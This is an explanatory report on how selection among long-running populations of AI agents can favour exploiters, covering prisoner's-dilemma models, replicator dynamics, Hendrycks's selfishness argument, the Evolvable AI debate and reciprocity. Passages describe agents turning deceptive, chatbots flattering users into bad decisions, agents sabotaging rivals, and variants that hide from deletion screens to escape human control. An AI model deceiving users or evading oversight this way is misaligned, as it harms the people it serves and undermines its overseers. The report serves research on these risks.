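# Selection for exploitation in long-running populations of AI agents

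## Selection, exploitation and persistence in a population of agents

Selection for exploitation occurs when agents that profit at others' expense become more common in a population because people or automatic rules copy them, or keep them running, more often than the rest. Biologists know this process from microbes and viruses. It has become a question for artificial intelligence because developers can now run many AI agents side by side for long periods, let them interact, and replace the ones that do badly. An AI agent here is a program that runs on a large language model and can take actions, such as placing orders or making payments, as well as talk.

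A hypothetical market has 100 such agents, which swap data sets and resell what they receive. Each agent has a prompt (its standing instructions, in plain English), a memory file with notes on past deals, and a cash balance. In each swap, both agents hand over their data at the same time and neither can inspect the other's data first, so either can pass off junk. At the end of each week, the operator's script deletes the five agents with the smallest balances and copies the five with the largest, and a language model slightly rewords each copied prompt. Each week is an epoch, which is a cycle of interaction after which agents may multiply, change or disappear. An epoch is also called a generation when agents are replaced. The operator lets the market run for 500 epochs without intervening.

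Nearly every agent delivers good data at first. By the end, the market may still be honest, or it may be full of cheats because the script kept copying them, even though no agent changed its behavior. Predicting and explaining the outcome requires a few exact terms.

### Two games and a definition of exploitation

A single swap in this market is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of conflict between private and common interest. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (deliver good data) or defect (deliver junk). The table gives one player's payoffs in the usual numerical version and in a simpler variant called the donation game.

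| Own move | Partner's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | b − c |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −c |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | b |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |

A player gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 3 if both cooperated. A game is a social dilemma if each player gains by defecting but all do better when all cooperate than when all defect. For repeated play, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) also requires the average of 5 and 0 to be lower than 3. Otherwise two players could do better by taking turns defecting than by always cooperating.

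Hauert's *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* uses the donation game as the basic form of the dilemma. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, where b is greater than c. A defector does neither. Defecting therefore saves exactly c no matter what the partner does, which makes the game easy to calculate with.

Exploitation here means gaining by a strategy that leaves the other party worse off than mutual cooperation would. In the table, it is the outcome in which one side takes 5 and the other, who could have had 3, gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. It distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves victims worse off than they were, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but on unfair terms. The definition used here covers both kinds. An agent that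 gets a partner to accept 1 when a cooperative deal would have given the partner 3 has exploited that partner, even if the partner had nothing before. This definition is useful because it needs no theory of fairness, provided that one knows what the partner would have received under mutual cooperation.

Defection is a move in a single round, and it counts as exploitation only when the other side cooperates. Two agents that send each other junk have both defected, but neither has exploited the other. Retaliation is harder to classify. Suppose agent A cheats agent B, then acts honestly in the next swap, where B cheats back. The second swap alone looks like exploitation, with 5 for B and 0 for A. Over both swaps, however, each agent gets 5, less than the 6 each would have received from mutual cooperation. It therefore seems right to judge a strategy over the whole run of dealings rather than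 round by round.

Microbiologists have found it useful to separate the two terms further. In work on *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather to form spores, *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* counts a strain as exploiting when it makes proportionally more spores mixed with another strain than it does alone. A strain that meets this test is not necessarily a defector, or fitter than the partner it exploits. Similarly, in the market of agents, a cheat may come out ahead in a swap and still leave fewer copies than an honest trader, for example if nobody deals with it twice.

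Hard competition also leaves somebody worse off. An agent that cleans its data more carefully takes customers from a rival, and the script may then delete the rival. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) classifies social behaviour by its effects on the actor and the recipient, and calls behaviour selfish if it benefits the actor and harms the recipient. That category is too broad here because it includes both the careful cleaner and the cheat, when only the cheat has spoiled a cooperative deal that was available.

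Exploitation is harder to distinguish from fair dealing when it involves prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from John Locke. Locke thought a merchant who ships corn to Dunkirk during a near famine may charge far more there than in a well-fed port, because the high price is the going rate in Dunkirk. But he thought a seller acts unjustly by charging 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally costs 100 because the buyer's ship is in distress. An agent that raises its price when data is scarce resembles the corn merchant. An agent that learns of a partner's deadline tonight and charges that partner fifty times the going rate resembles the anchor seller, and it exploits the partner even though the partner may be glad of the deal. This classification treats the going rate as the cooperative outcome. A payoff table specifies that outcome, but in a real market somebody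 has to argue for it, and people who choose different baselines will count different numbers of exploiters in the same records.

A parasite is a replicator that uses another's copying machinery or resources without contributing to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, which interact with the environment as single units and are directly subject to selection. In the market, prompts and memory notes are replicators and the running agent is the interactor. A parasite is often also an exploiter. *Cooperative Virus-Virus Interactions* describes viruses that avoid making a shared product, such as the protein shell, and use what others make. A memory note that ends with a request to pass it on to every trading partner is a parasite, as are some programs in simulated ecosystems,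 because its hosts copy it and get nothing in return. But if the note only takes up a little storage space, the term "exploiter" doesn't really fit, because there is no deal between note and host and so no mutual cooperation for the outcome to fall short of.

### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential propagation), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). In a later version, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called the three principles necessary as well as sufficient.

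AI agents can meet all of these conditions without any biology. Variation arises whenever someone edits a prompt or a language model rewords it. Heredity needs only a correlation between parent and offspring, and Lewontin explicitly allows cultural inheritance, so a copied prompt or memory file is enough. When memories are copied, whatever an agent has learned in its lifetime, including which partners are easy to cheat, can pass directly to its successors. Differential propagation occurs when users switch from one model to another, or when an operator removes unprofitable agents and copies profitable ones. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list such discarding and replacement by developers and users among the selection pressures that could become more relevant in future. They regard gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights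 during training, as the most salient pressure on today's systems. In a population that runs for many epochs, adjusting a single network is better classed as learning, because it changes an agent without changing which agents there are.

Selection stops if any one of these conditions is missing. If the script deleted agents at random, cheats would be no more likely to survive than other agents. If every replacement started from the same default prompt with an empty memory, a cheat could make a lot of money but could not pass on its behavior. And if all the agents in the market were exact clones with the same memories, selection would have no differences to act on.

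Selection does not require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster becomes the larger share of the population, although neither takes anything from the other. Competition can also occur without selection. Hammond and colleagues note that competitive pressure may exist even where adaptation is impossible. An example would be a fixed set of trading programs that compete for every penny for a year while nobody replaces or changes any of them.

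Selection also does not require anyone to intend it. Lewontin reports experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on bare RNA molecules in a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary type by more than a thousand to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on what the experimenters had put in the tube.

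A market can fill with cheating agents even if none of them plans to cheat. A reworded prompt might drop the sentence about checking data before delivery. The agent using that prompt then saves the cost of checking, grows richer and multiplies. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced selection among language-model agents that never learned the payment rule. Words such as "cheat" suggest a motive, and Ghoul, Griffin and West acknowledge this complaint in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*. They defend the term by treating the individual as if it maximised something, which is a device for predicting behaviour. "Exploiter" can be read the same way when it refers to a prompt.

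### How fast cooperators can disappear

The replicator dynamics put selection into an equation: a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. Let x be the share of cooperators, f_C their average payoff and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dx/dt = x (f_C − f̄)

Suppose that the population is large, that agents meet at random, and that each pair plays the donation game once. A cooperator receives b with probability x and always pays c, so f_C = xb − c. A defector earns f_D = xb. The population average is x(b − c). As Hauert shows, subtracting the average from the cooperators' payoff leaves −c(1 − x), and the equation becomes

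dx/dt = −c x (1 − x)

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point. The speed of the decline is easiest to see in the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of cooperators to defectors. Dividing the equation by x(1 − x) shows that the log-odds fall at the constant rate c. With c = 1, they fall by 1 per unit of time.

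A population with 99% cooperators has odds of 99 to 1, or log-odds of about 4.6. At 1% cooperators the log-odds are about −4.6, so the fall from 99% to 1% takes about 9.2 units of time. The decline looks harmless at first, with 97% still cooperating after one unit and 90% after 2.4 units. The share then drops from 90% to 10% in the next 4.4 units. An operator who checked early could easily conclude that the market was stable.

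The speed at which defectors take over does not depend on the benefit b. Cooperators help whomever they meet, so both types receive the same help on average and differ only in the cost c that cooperators bear. Under these assumptions, a larger b does not save cooperation and only increases the population's loss, as the average payoff falls from 0.99(b − c) to 0.01(b − c). In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defectors also take over, but sooner, after about 6.6 time units, because defecting against a cooperator gains 2.

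The number of epochs in a unit depends on how strongly payoffs affect copying, which Hammond and colleagues call the intensity of selection. For AI agents, this includes how quickly users drop one agent for another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's generation-by-generation version, each agent's fitness is a base value plus its payoffs. With b = 3 and c = 1, the fall from 99% to 1% takes roughly 100 generations if the base is 10, and fewer than 30 if it is 2.

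The gloomy result also depends on the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Hauert compares it with the snowdrift game, in which two drivers can clear a blocked road. A driver who shovels alone still gets home, so shovelling is the better choice if the other driver will not. If b is the benefit of getting home and c is the effort of clearing the road, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − c/(2b − c), which is 80% when b = 3 and c = 1. Cooperators do not die out, but there is still a conflict of interest, because everyone earns 2.4 at that mixture and would earn 2.5 if all shovelled. Agents that share a database might be in this position if any one of them could do the work of repairing it.

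Selection can settle on an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Formally, for every alternative, either the common strategy scores higher against itself than the alternative scores against it, or the two scores are equal and the common strategy scores higher against the alternative than the alternative scores against itself. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition, because a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 while the defectors get 1 from each other. Unconditional cooperation is not stable, because a lone defector among cooperators gets 5 while the cooperators get 3 from each other.

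The condition on ties is needed because a newcomer that only matches the residents can still spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a population in which everybody earns 1, and a newcomer that earns 1 against the residents but 2 against its own kind. A single newcomer has no advantage but might survive by luck. Once there are two and they meet, they earn more than anyone else, and selection then favors them until they take over. The definition also covers only rare newcomers, so a stable population is sure to resist them only below some threshold share. An operator who launches a large batch of identical agents at once may exceed that threshold.

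### What carries over between epochs

All of these calculations concern agents that meet once and forget, whereas the agents in the imaginary market persist. Persistence means carrying memory, resources or identity over from one epoch to the next. Agents can keep some of these without the others. For example, an operator may wipe their notes but leave their balances, or leave both and issue new names.

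Memory helps honest agents avoid a partner that has cheated them, but it also helps an exploiter remember which partners never check. Resources let a successful exploiter survive on its gains after others have stopped dealing with it, though they also let an honest agent survive one or two bad deals that would otherwise have led to its deletion. A lasting identity lets a bad reputation follow an agent, but it also lets an exploiter build trust over many small deals and then abuse it in a large one.

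Copying agents creates an identity problem that human traders don't face. If a copy inherits its parent's name, it starts with a reputation it didn't earn. Giving each copy a new name avoids this, but lets copies of a known cheat start with a clean record.

### Changes that look like selection

Suppose that after 200 epochs the share of good deliveries has fallen from 95% to 70%. Selection may have caused the drop, with the script deleting honest agents and copying cheats, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

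Agents may have changed through learning rather than selection. If an agent reads in its own notes that junk sold as well as good data and acts on this, its behavior changes without anyone copying or deleting it. Pilgrim and colleagues make this distinction when discussing an earlier study in which bidding agents became deceptive by rewriting their own instructions. They describe that as an individual process, not selection in a population.

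Behavioural drift is a change in what an agent does over a long run, without any copying or removal of agents. Learning also fits this definition, so the term is best reserved for changes that are not driven by payoff. For example, an agent whose memory file has grown to hundreds of pages may lose track of the instruction to check its data, whether or not this increases its payoff.

Mutation bias is a tendency of the copying step itself to push variants in one direction. If the model that rewords prompts tends to shorten them, it may remove the sentence about checking data slightly more often than it adds one, and honesty will decline even if honest agents and cheats have equal numbers of offspring. Chance also matters in small populations, since five deletions may happen to fall on honest agents. Biologists call this effect drift too, but it changes the shares of different agents in the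 population, whereas behavioural drift is a change within one agent.

A small example shows how the causes mix. Take four agents, of which two deliver good data every time and two deliver it half the time, so the average is 75%. The script deletes one of the honest agents and makes a second copy of one of the half-time agents. If nothing else changes, the average falls to 62.5%, a loss of 12.5 points due to unequal copying. Now suppose that each of the four agents in the new epoch also delivers 5 points less than the agent it continues or descends from, which brings the average down to 57.5%. The extra 5 points might come from learning, behavioural drift or mutation bias, and records of which agents were copied are not enough to distinguish between these. Nor are they enough to determine whether the first 12.5 points were lost because cheating gave an advantage or by chance.

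To test whether selection makes prompts drift towards cheating, an experimenter needs a second set of runs as a control. These runs have the same tasks, starting prompts and rewording step, but the agents to delete and copy are chosen by lottery. Variation and heredity remain, but an agent's success no longer affects whether it leaves offspring. If prompts drift towards cheating in the lottery runs too, selection did not cause that part of the change, and only the difference between the two sets of runs is evidence for selection. Each set needs several runs, because any two runs will differ by chance. The lottery should also replace at least as many agents per epoch as the market does. Mutation bias accumulates with each act of copying, so a control with too little turnover would understate that bias and make the effect of selection look larger than it is.

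Agents can still learn under a lottery. If they keep their notes, they can discover cheating in both sets of runs, and under selection the discovery will also spread by copying. Wiping every memory at the end of each epoch prevents agents from carrying such discoveries into the next one. The reverse test keeps the memories and stops all copying and deletion, so any change that still appears must have happened inside the agents.

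## The case that selection favours exploiters

On the most pessimistic view, a market like the one with 100 agents will fill with cheats even if its operator and every developer involved would prefer honest agents. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the best-known argument for this kind of pessimism. Hendrycks worries mainly about what AI agents will do to people, not to each other, and this turns out to matter. The argument comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

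1. AI agents will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble the agents that came before them.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread more than others.
4. Competition will be intense enough for this process to override what developers intend.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.
6. The mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate will not protect people from AI agents.
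7. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

### Does selection apply, and in which direction?

Premises 1 to 3 are Lewontin's conditions for selection, and there is good evidence for them. Companies, armies and private users want different things from their agents, so Hendrycks expects many kinds of agent rather than a single dominant system. Inheritance doesn't require copying, since a company that trains a new model from scratch still reuses the architectures, data sets and training environments that worked before. How much a population changes depends on the number of generations, not years, so a population of agents could change a great deal in an afternoon.

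Hendrycks backs these premises with the Price equation, which splits the change in the average of any trait into two parts. If z is an agent's value for the trait, w is the number of agents that continue or descend from it, and a bar marks an average, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the number of descendants, so it is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. The second term measures how much descendants differ in the trait from the agents they came from. In the earlier example of four agents, where good deliveries fell from 75% to 57.5%, the first term is −12.5 points and the second is −5.

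The equation contains no biology, which is why Hendrycks can apply it to AI. But it applies equally to honesty and cheating, so we can't use it alone to predict which will spread. That depends on the sign of the covariance, which somebody has to measure or argue for. Hendrycks writes that Lewontin's conditions turn AI risk into "a question of degree". This is true of the strength of selection, but the conditions don't determine its direction.

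### Why a company's choices might count as natural selection

One objection to premise 4 is that people decide which AI systems to build, copy and delete, so the process looks more like dog breeding than natural selection. Hendrycks replies that these people have less freedom than they seem to. A company that chooses a safer but less profitable agent loses ground to a rival that doesn't, so competition shapes its choices more than its values do. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

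A choice made under pressure still seems to be selection, and the operator's script in the market selects agents whatever we call it. But calling the choice selection does not show which traits competing companies will choose. If customers leave whenever an agent cheats them, a company that cares only about profit will still pick honest agents.

The historical evidence is mixed. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand, and Hendrycks takes this as a sign that competition erodes safety. The move shows that developers gave up a safety property for performance, but not that they chose systems that exploit anyone, since a system can be both opaque and honest.

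In another of Hendrycks's examples, however, selection among products eliminated one that served its users badly. Microsoft made Internet Explorer necessary for some websites and stopped users from removing it, but people abandoned it anyway because it was slow, unstable and insecure.

### Why selection might produce selfishness

Most of the support for premise 5 comes from animals. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner, and by one estimate such killings account for a quarter of cub deaths. Cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise. These cases show that selection can produce ruthless behavior. Applying this to AI agents is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is weakest where people copy agents because the agents are useful to them.

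Hendrycks also makes an argument that doesn't rely on examples from animals. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also commit a profitable crime when nobody is looking, so it should do at least as well and sometimes better. This is probably the best argument in the paper, but it assumes that others treat the two agents alike. If trading partners can tell them apart, they may refuse to deal with the second, which will then lose more than it gains from its extra options.

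For premise 6, Hendrycks goes through the usual explanations of cooperation and argues that each fails between AI agents and people. Reciprocity works only while both sides have something to offer, and highly capable agents may eventually gain as little from helping us as we gain from helping ravens. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same argument using gorillas as the example. Kin selection favors helping relatives if the cost divided by the benefit is less than the degree of relatedness. (Hendrycks reverses this inequality, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) AI agents are far more similar to each other than to us, so kin selection would make them favor their own kind. Group selection would do the same if groups made up only of AI agents outperformed groups that include people.

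Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* makes a related argument. Between two parties, helpful behavior that does nothing for the helper persists only if the recipient is kin, can reward the helper or can bully it. The ability to reward or bully depends on how much power the recipient has, so people who lose their power over the environment they share with AI systems would also lose the systems' help.

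But if this reasoning is correct, agents should treat each other fairly well. The traders in the market have plenty to offer one another and can retaliate, and two copies of the same prompt are as closely related as anything can be. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity could develop within a community of AIs, but in the same paper he also warns that evolution could leave AIs "locked in perpetual conflict". The argument about people's weakness supports only the first of these predictions.

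### From selfish to exploitative

The title of Ramsey and Tao's 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, rejects the emphasis on selfishness. Hendrycks's own definition gives one reason to doubt that emphasis. He defines selfish behavior as behavior that helps to spread an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. By this definition, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish, because its death protects relatives that carry the same genes. An AI system so charming that people object to its deletion is also selfish, and so, often, is one that is altruistic towards other AIs but not towards people.

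Exploitation, by contrast, requires a victim, so the bee exploits nobody, and the charming system may not either. If users copy the agents that treat them honestly, then honesty spreads an agent's information and is "selfish" in Hendrycks's sense. The claim that selection favors selfish agents is then close to a truism. It doesn't show that selection favors agents that are selfish in the ordinary sense, which is what the conclusion that agents will deceive and manipulate requires.

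Evidence that exploiting a partner leads to more copies of the exploiter would close the gap. Whether it does depends partly on whether the victims influence which agents are copied. In the market they have no influence, because the script uses only balances. Where customers choose which agents to keep, the victims do the selecting, so an exploiter has to keep them from noticing the exploitation.

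Flattery is one way to do that. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disagrees with the pessimists, arguing that people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes them submissive and sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), with no drive to control or exploit anyone. However, it also warns that chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, with terrible results. Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful, for example through sycophancy, among the traits that could help an AI system spread.

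So the two sides agree about the behaviour more than their language suggests. Suppose a chatbot flatters a customer into a bad investment and keeps the subscription as a result. It has gained from leaving the customer worse off than honest advice would have, which is exploitation as this report defines it, no matter how submissive the chatbot is. Selection by users is therefore no guarantee against exploiters, although this doesn't support everything Hendrycks predicts, since a flatterer need not seek power or resist deletion.

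### Dispositions and capabilities

Hammond and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by naming particular traits and the conditions that would favor them. They distinguish undesirable capabilities, which are things an agent can do, from undesirable dispositions, which are roughly character traits that affect how an agent pursues whatever goal it has. Their examples of dispositions include vengefulness, aggression, dishonesty and spite towards outsiders. The two can interact, since an agent might become deceptive only after learning to deceive reliably.

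They suggest that bad dispositions could spread if developers select agents on performance relative to other agents, or if the agents have directly opposed objectives, as when several try to control the same limited resource. Competition alone would not spread these dispositions if, as with the trading programs, nobody replaces or changes the agents.

Whether selection on relative performance rewards sabotage can depend on how many agents compete. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of its balance to make one rival lose 3. In a contest between two agents, the saboteur gains 2 on its rival. In a market of 100, its balance falls by 1 and the average falls by 0.04, so it ends up 0.96 worse off relative to the average. With these numbers, sabotaging a single rival improves an agent's position relative to the average only if there are fewer than four agents.

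The result changes if the agent can spoil a shared data source, losing 1 itself but making each of the other 99 agents lose 3. The average then falls by 2.98, and the saboteur gains 1.98 relative to it. This kind of sabotage gives an advantage in a population of any size, provided that each rival loses more than the saboteur does. It would give no advantage if the operator kept every agent that earned more than a fixed amount and had room for all of them. Researchers can therefore test this account by changing the copying rule, while a general claim about selfishness is harder to test this way.

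Hammond and colleagues also mention dispositions that models pick up from human data, such as the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Selection in the population could spread these dispositions if they benefit the agents that have them, though it doesn't create them.

The proposed mechanism for capabilities is an arms race, in which agents exploit each other's weaknesses and so force each other to fix them and develop new skills. The evidence for this is experimental. In Baker and colleagues (2019), agents playing hide and seek learned sophisticated coordination and tool use. In Blumenkamp and Prorok (2021), an agent whose interests partly conflicted with those of others learned to manipulate them through a shared communication channel.

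Both experiments used reinforcement learning, in which agents adjust their behavior in response to rewards, so they show what agents can learn by competing, not what happens when an operator copies winners and deletes losers. Hide and seek is also a poor model of exploitation because hiders and seekers have opposed goals, so there is no cooperation for either side to undermine. The manipulated channel is closer to the market, where a skill one agent learns could spread to others through copied memories.

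### Evolvable AI and the problem of escape

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry present a more recent version of the pessimistic view, with closer attention to who controls reproduction. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to an article in Stuff, they accept that catastrophe is less likely under breeder-like control.

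The market of 100 agents doesn't fit neatly into either category. The operator decides how many agents to copy each week, as a breeder would. But an agent's balance depends on what the other agents will fall for, which the operator never chose as a criterion. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They would assess the whole system around a model, not just the model. This seems sensible for the market, where the deletion rule and the copied memories matter as much as the language model.

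Müller and colleagues think some current techniques are already "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes their main example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on benchmarks. People still choose the benchmarks, so the process looks more like breeding than "edging closer" to an ecosystem suggests. Boudry considers the warning overstated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that uncertainty does not excuse delaying precautions against serious harm.

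They also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, gives two reasons: AI systems could inherit traits that their predecessors acquired, and they could improve themselves by design instead of depending on chance mutations. The article in Stuff adds a comparison with bacteria, which can take up genes from one another. A language model might similarly predict which functions it needs to survive and then find the code for them. These are plausible reasons to expect fast change, but they apply to any trait that selection favours and give no reason to think that trait will be exploitation.

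TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the claim that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select for traits that help systems escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The comparison is an analogy, but simple arithmetic supports the claim if agents differ in how easy they are to catch and their copies inherit the difference. Suppose a weekly screen deletes 90% of ordinary unauthorized copies but only 80% of a variant that hides better. The variant survives at twice the rate, so the ratio of variants to ordinary copies doubles every week. A variant that starts as one copy in a thousand makes up about half of the survivors after ten weeks. With a laxer screen that catches 10% of ordinary copies and 5% of the variant, the same change takes about 128 weeks.

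Strict controls need not backfire, even when they select for escape. If each copy leaves four new ones before the weekly screen replaces the old generation, ordinary copies leave 0.4 survivors each and the variant leaves 0.8. The variant becomes a larger share of a population that is dying out. Its numbers can grow only if each copy makes more than five others, or if it gets better at hiding before it disappears. The claim that controls select for escape is therefore much weaker than the claim that copies will escape, although the press release still calls for human control of AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

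Exploitation and hiding from a screen are different traits, but they can go together. If the market's operator starts to delete agents that deliver junk, cheats survive by being hard to catch, which honest agents don't need to be. If cheats that escape leave twice as many copies as honest agents, the screen has to catch more than half of the cheats each week to stop them from spreading, and it has to keep doing so as the easiest ones to catch disappear.

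## The case that repeated dealings hold exploiters in check

Agents that have been cheated can help stop a cheat, as an operator's screen can. They may remember it and send it junk if they meet it again. Under the replicator equation, cooperators died out partly because every encounter was a first encounter, so agents couldn't respond to a partner's record. With direct reciprocity, agents decide whether to cooperate based on how a partner has treated them. On the optimistic view, this keeps exploiters rare, at least where the same agents deal with each other many times.

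### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this view famous. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes computer tournaments in which experts submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, had the highest average score although it was the shortest program. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it answers defection with defection, it goes back to cooperating when its partner does, and other players can easily work out its strategy.

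Tit-for-tat came first overall without beating any opponent. It defects only after its partner has defected, so the best it can get from a match is a draw. It came first because it scored well with every program that cooperated, while the aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

A tournament doesn't involve selection, since nobody copies the winners. Axelrod therefore added an ecological simulation, in which a program's share of the next generation depended on how well it scored against the current mix. No new programs appeared and none changed, so this was selection without learning or mutation. Programs that exploited weak opponents did well at first, but after those opponents disappeared, they disappeared too. One of them, which had placed well in the second tournament, increased its share for about 200 generations and was extinct by the thousandth.

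A smaller example shows the same rise and fall. Suppose agents play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each pair plays ten rounds. At first, 70% of the agents always cooperate, 10% always defect and 20% play tit-for-tat. A defector earns 30 against an unconditional cooperator but only 3 against a tit-for-tat player, who helps once and then stops. If fitness is a base value of 10 plus the average payoff per match, defectors climb to 37% of the population by generation 14. By then too few unconditional cooperators are left to exploit, and defectors fall below 1% by generation 30. Tit-for-tat ends up with about 75% of the population and unconditional cooperators with about 24%, whereas defectors would have taken over if no agents had played tit-for-tat.

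The tournaments are weaker evidence for tit-for-tat itself than their fame suggests, because the ranking depended on who entered. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had submitted it. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly, since one accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a cycle of retaliation. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that performs well across diverse conditions. Algebra is a better way than tournaments to make the general case for reciprocity.

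### When reciprocity pays

Let w be the probability that two agents who have just dealt with each other will do so again. A relationship then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, which is ten rounds if w = 0.9. In a population of tit-for-tat players, each earns b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) over a whole relationship. A defector who enters this population gets b in the first round of each relationship and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists defectors if

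(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b

When w, the chance of another round, is exactly c/b, a lone defector does as well as the cooperators around it. With b = 3 and c = 1, w has to be at least 1/3, so relationships need to last only 1.5 rounds on average. Unlike in the one-shot game, a larger benefit helps cooperators, because a defector has more future help to lose.

A subtler cheat could alternate between defecting and cooperating, so that tit-for-tat keeps forgiving it. In the donation game, alternating beats steady cooperation only if constant defection does too. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, constant defection loses its advantage over cooperation once w reaches 1/2, but alternating keeps its advantage until w reaches 2/3.

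It is harder for tit-for-tat to get started among defectors. Let p be its share of the population. A tit-for-tat player earns (b − c)/(1 − w) from each of its own kind and loses c to each defector, while a defector earns b from each tit-for-tat player. Comparing the averages shows that tit-for-tat does better if

p > c(1 − w)/(w(b − c))

For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the threshold is about 5.6%. The formula assumes a large population. In a market of 100 agents, where nobody trades with itself, the threshold is seven tit-for-tat players. If w is only 0.5, the threshold rises to 50%. A lone tit-for-tat player can't spread by selection, because it loses c to everyone it meets and gets nothing back. Chance, or assortment between agents of the same type, has to bring the first few together.

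A market that runs for 500 epochs, or even forever, can have a low w, because w concerns a particular pair of agents. The number of repeat dealings per pair therefore matters more than how long the population runs. Suppose that each of the 100 agents makes one swap a week with a random partner, and that the five weekly deletions fall at random. After a swap, the chance that the same two agents will meet again before the script deletes one of them is only about 9%, well below the 1/3 that tit-for-tat needs. If each agent makes 50 swaps a week, the chance is above 80%.

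### A strategy that extorts

Tit-for-tat deals well with partners that simply defect. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a cleverer kind of exploiter. Their zero-determinant strategies force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does. Some of these, called extortion strategies, fix the player's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff (1 in the standard game) at a chosen multiple of the opponent's surplus.

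An extortioner needs to remember only the last round. The following strategy has an extortion factor of 3:

| What happened in the last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The proof that this works is short. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, give a general version that avoids determinants. In a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. Let v_CC be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, v_CD the share in which only the extortioner does, and v_DC the share in which only the partner does. Then

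(2/13)v_CC + (1/2)v_CD = (7/26)v_DC

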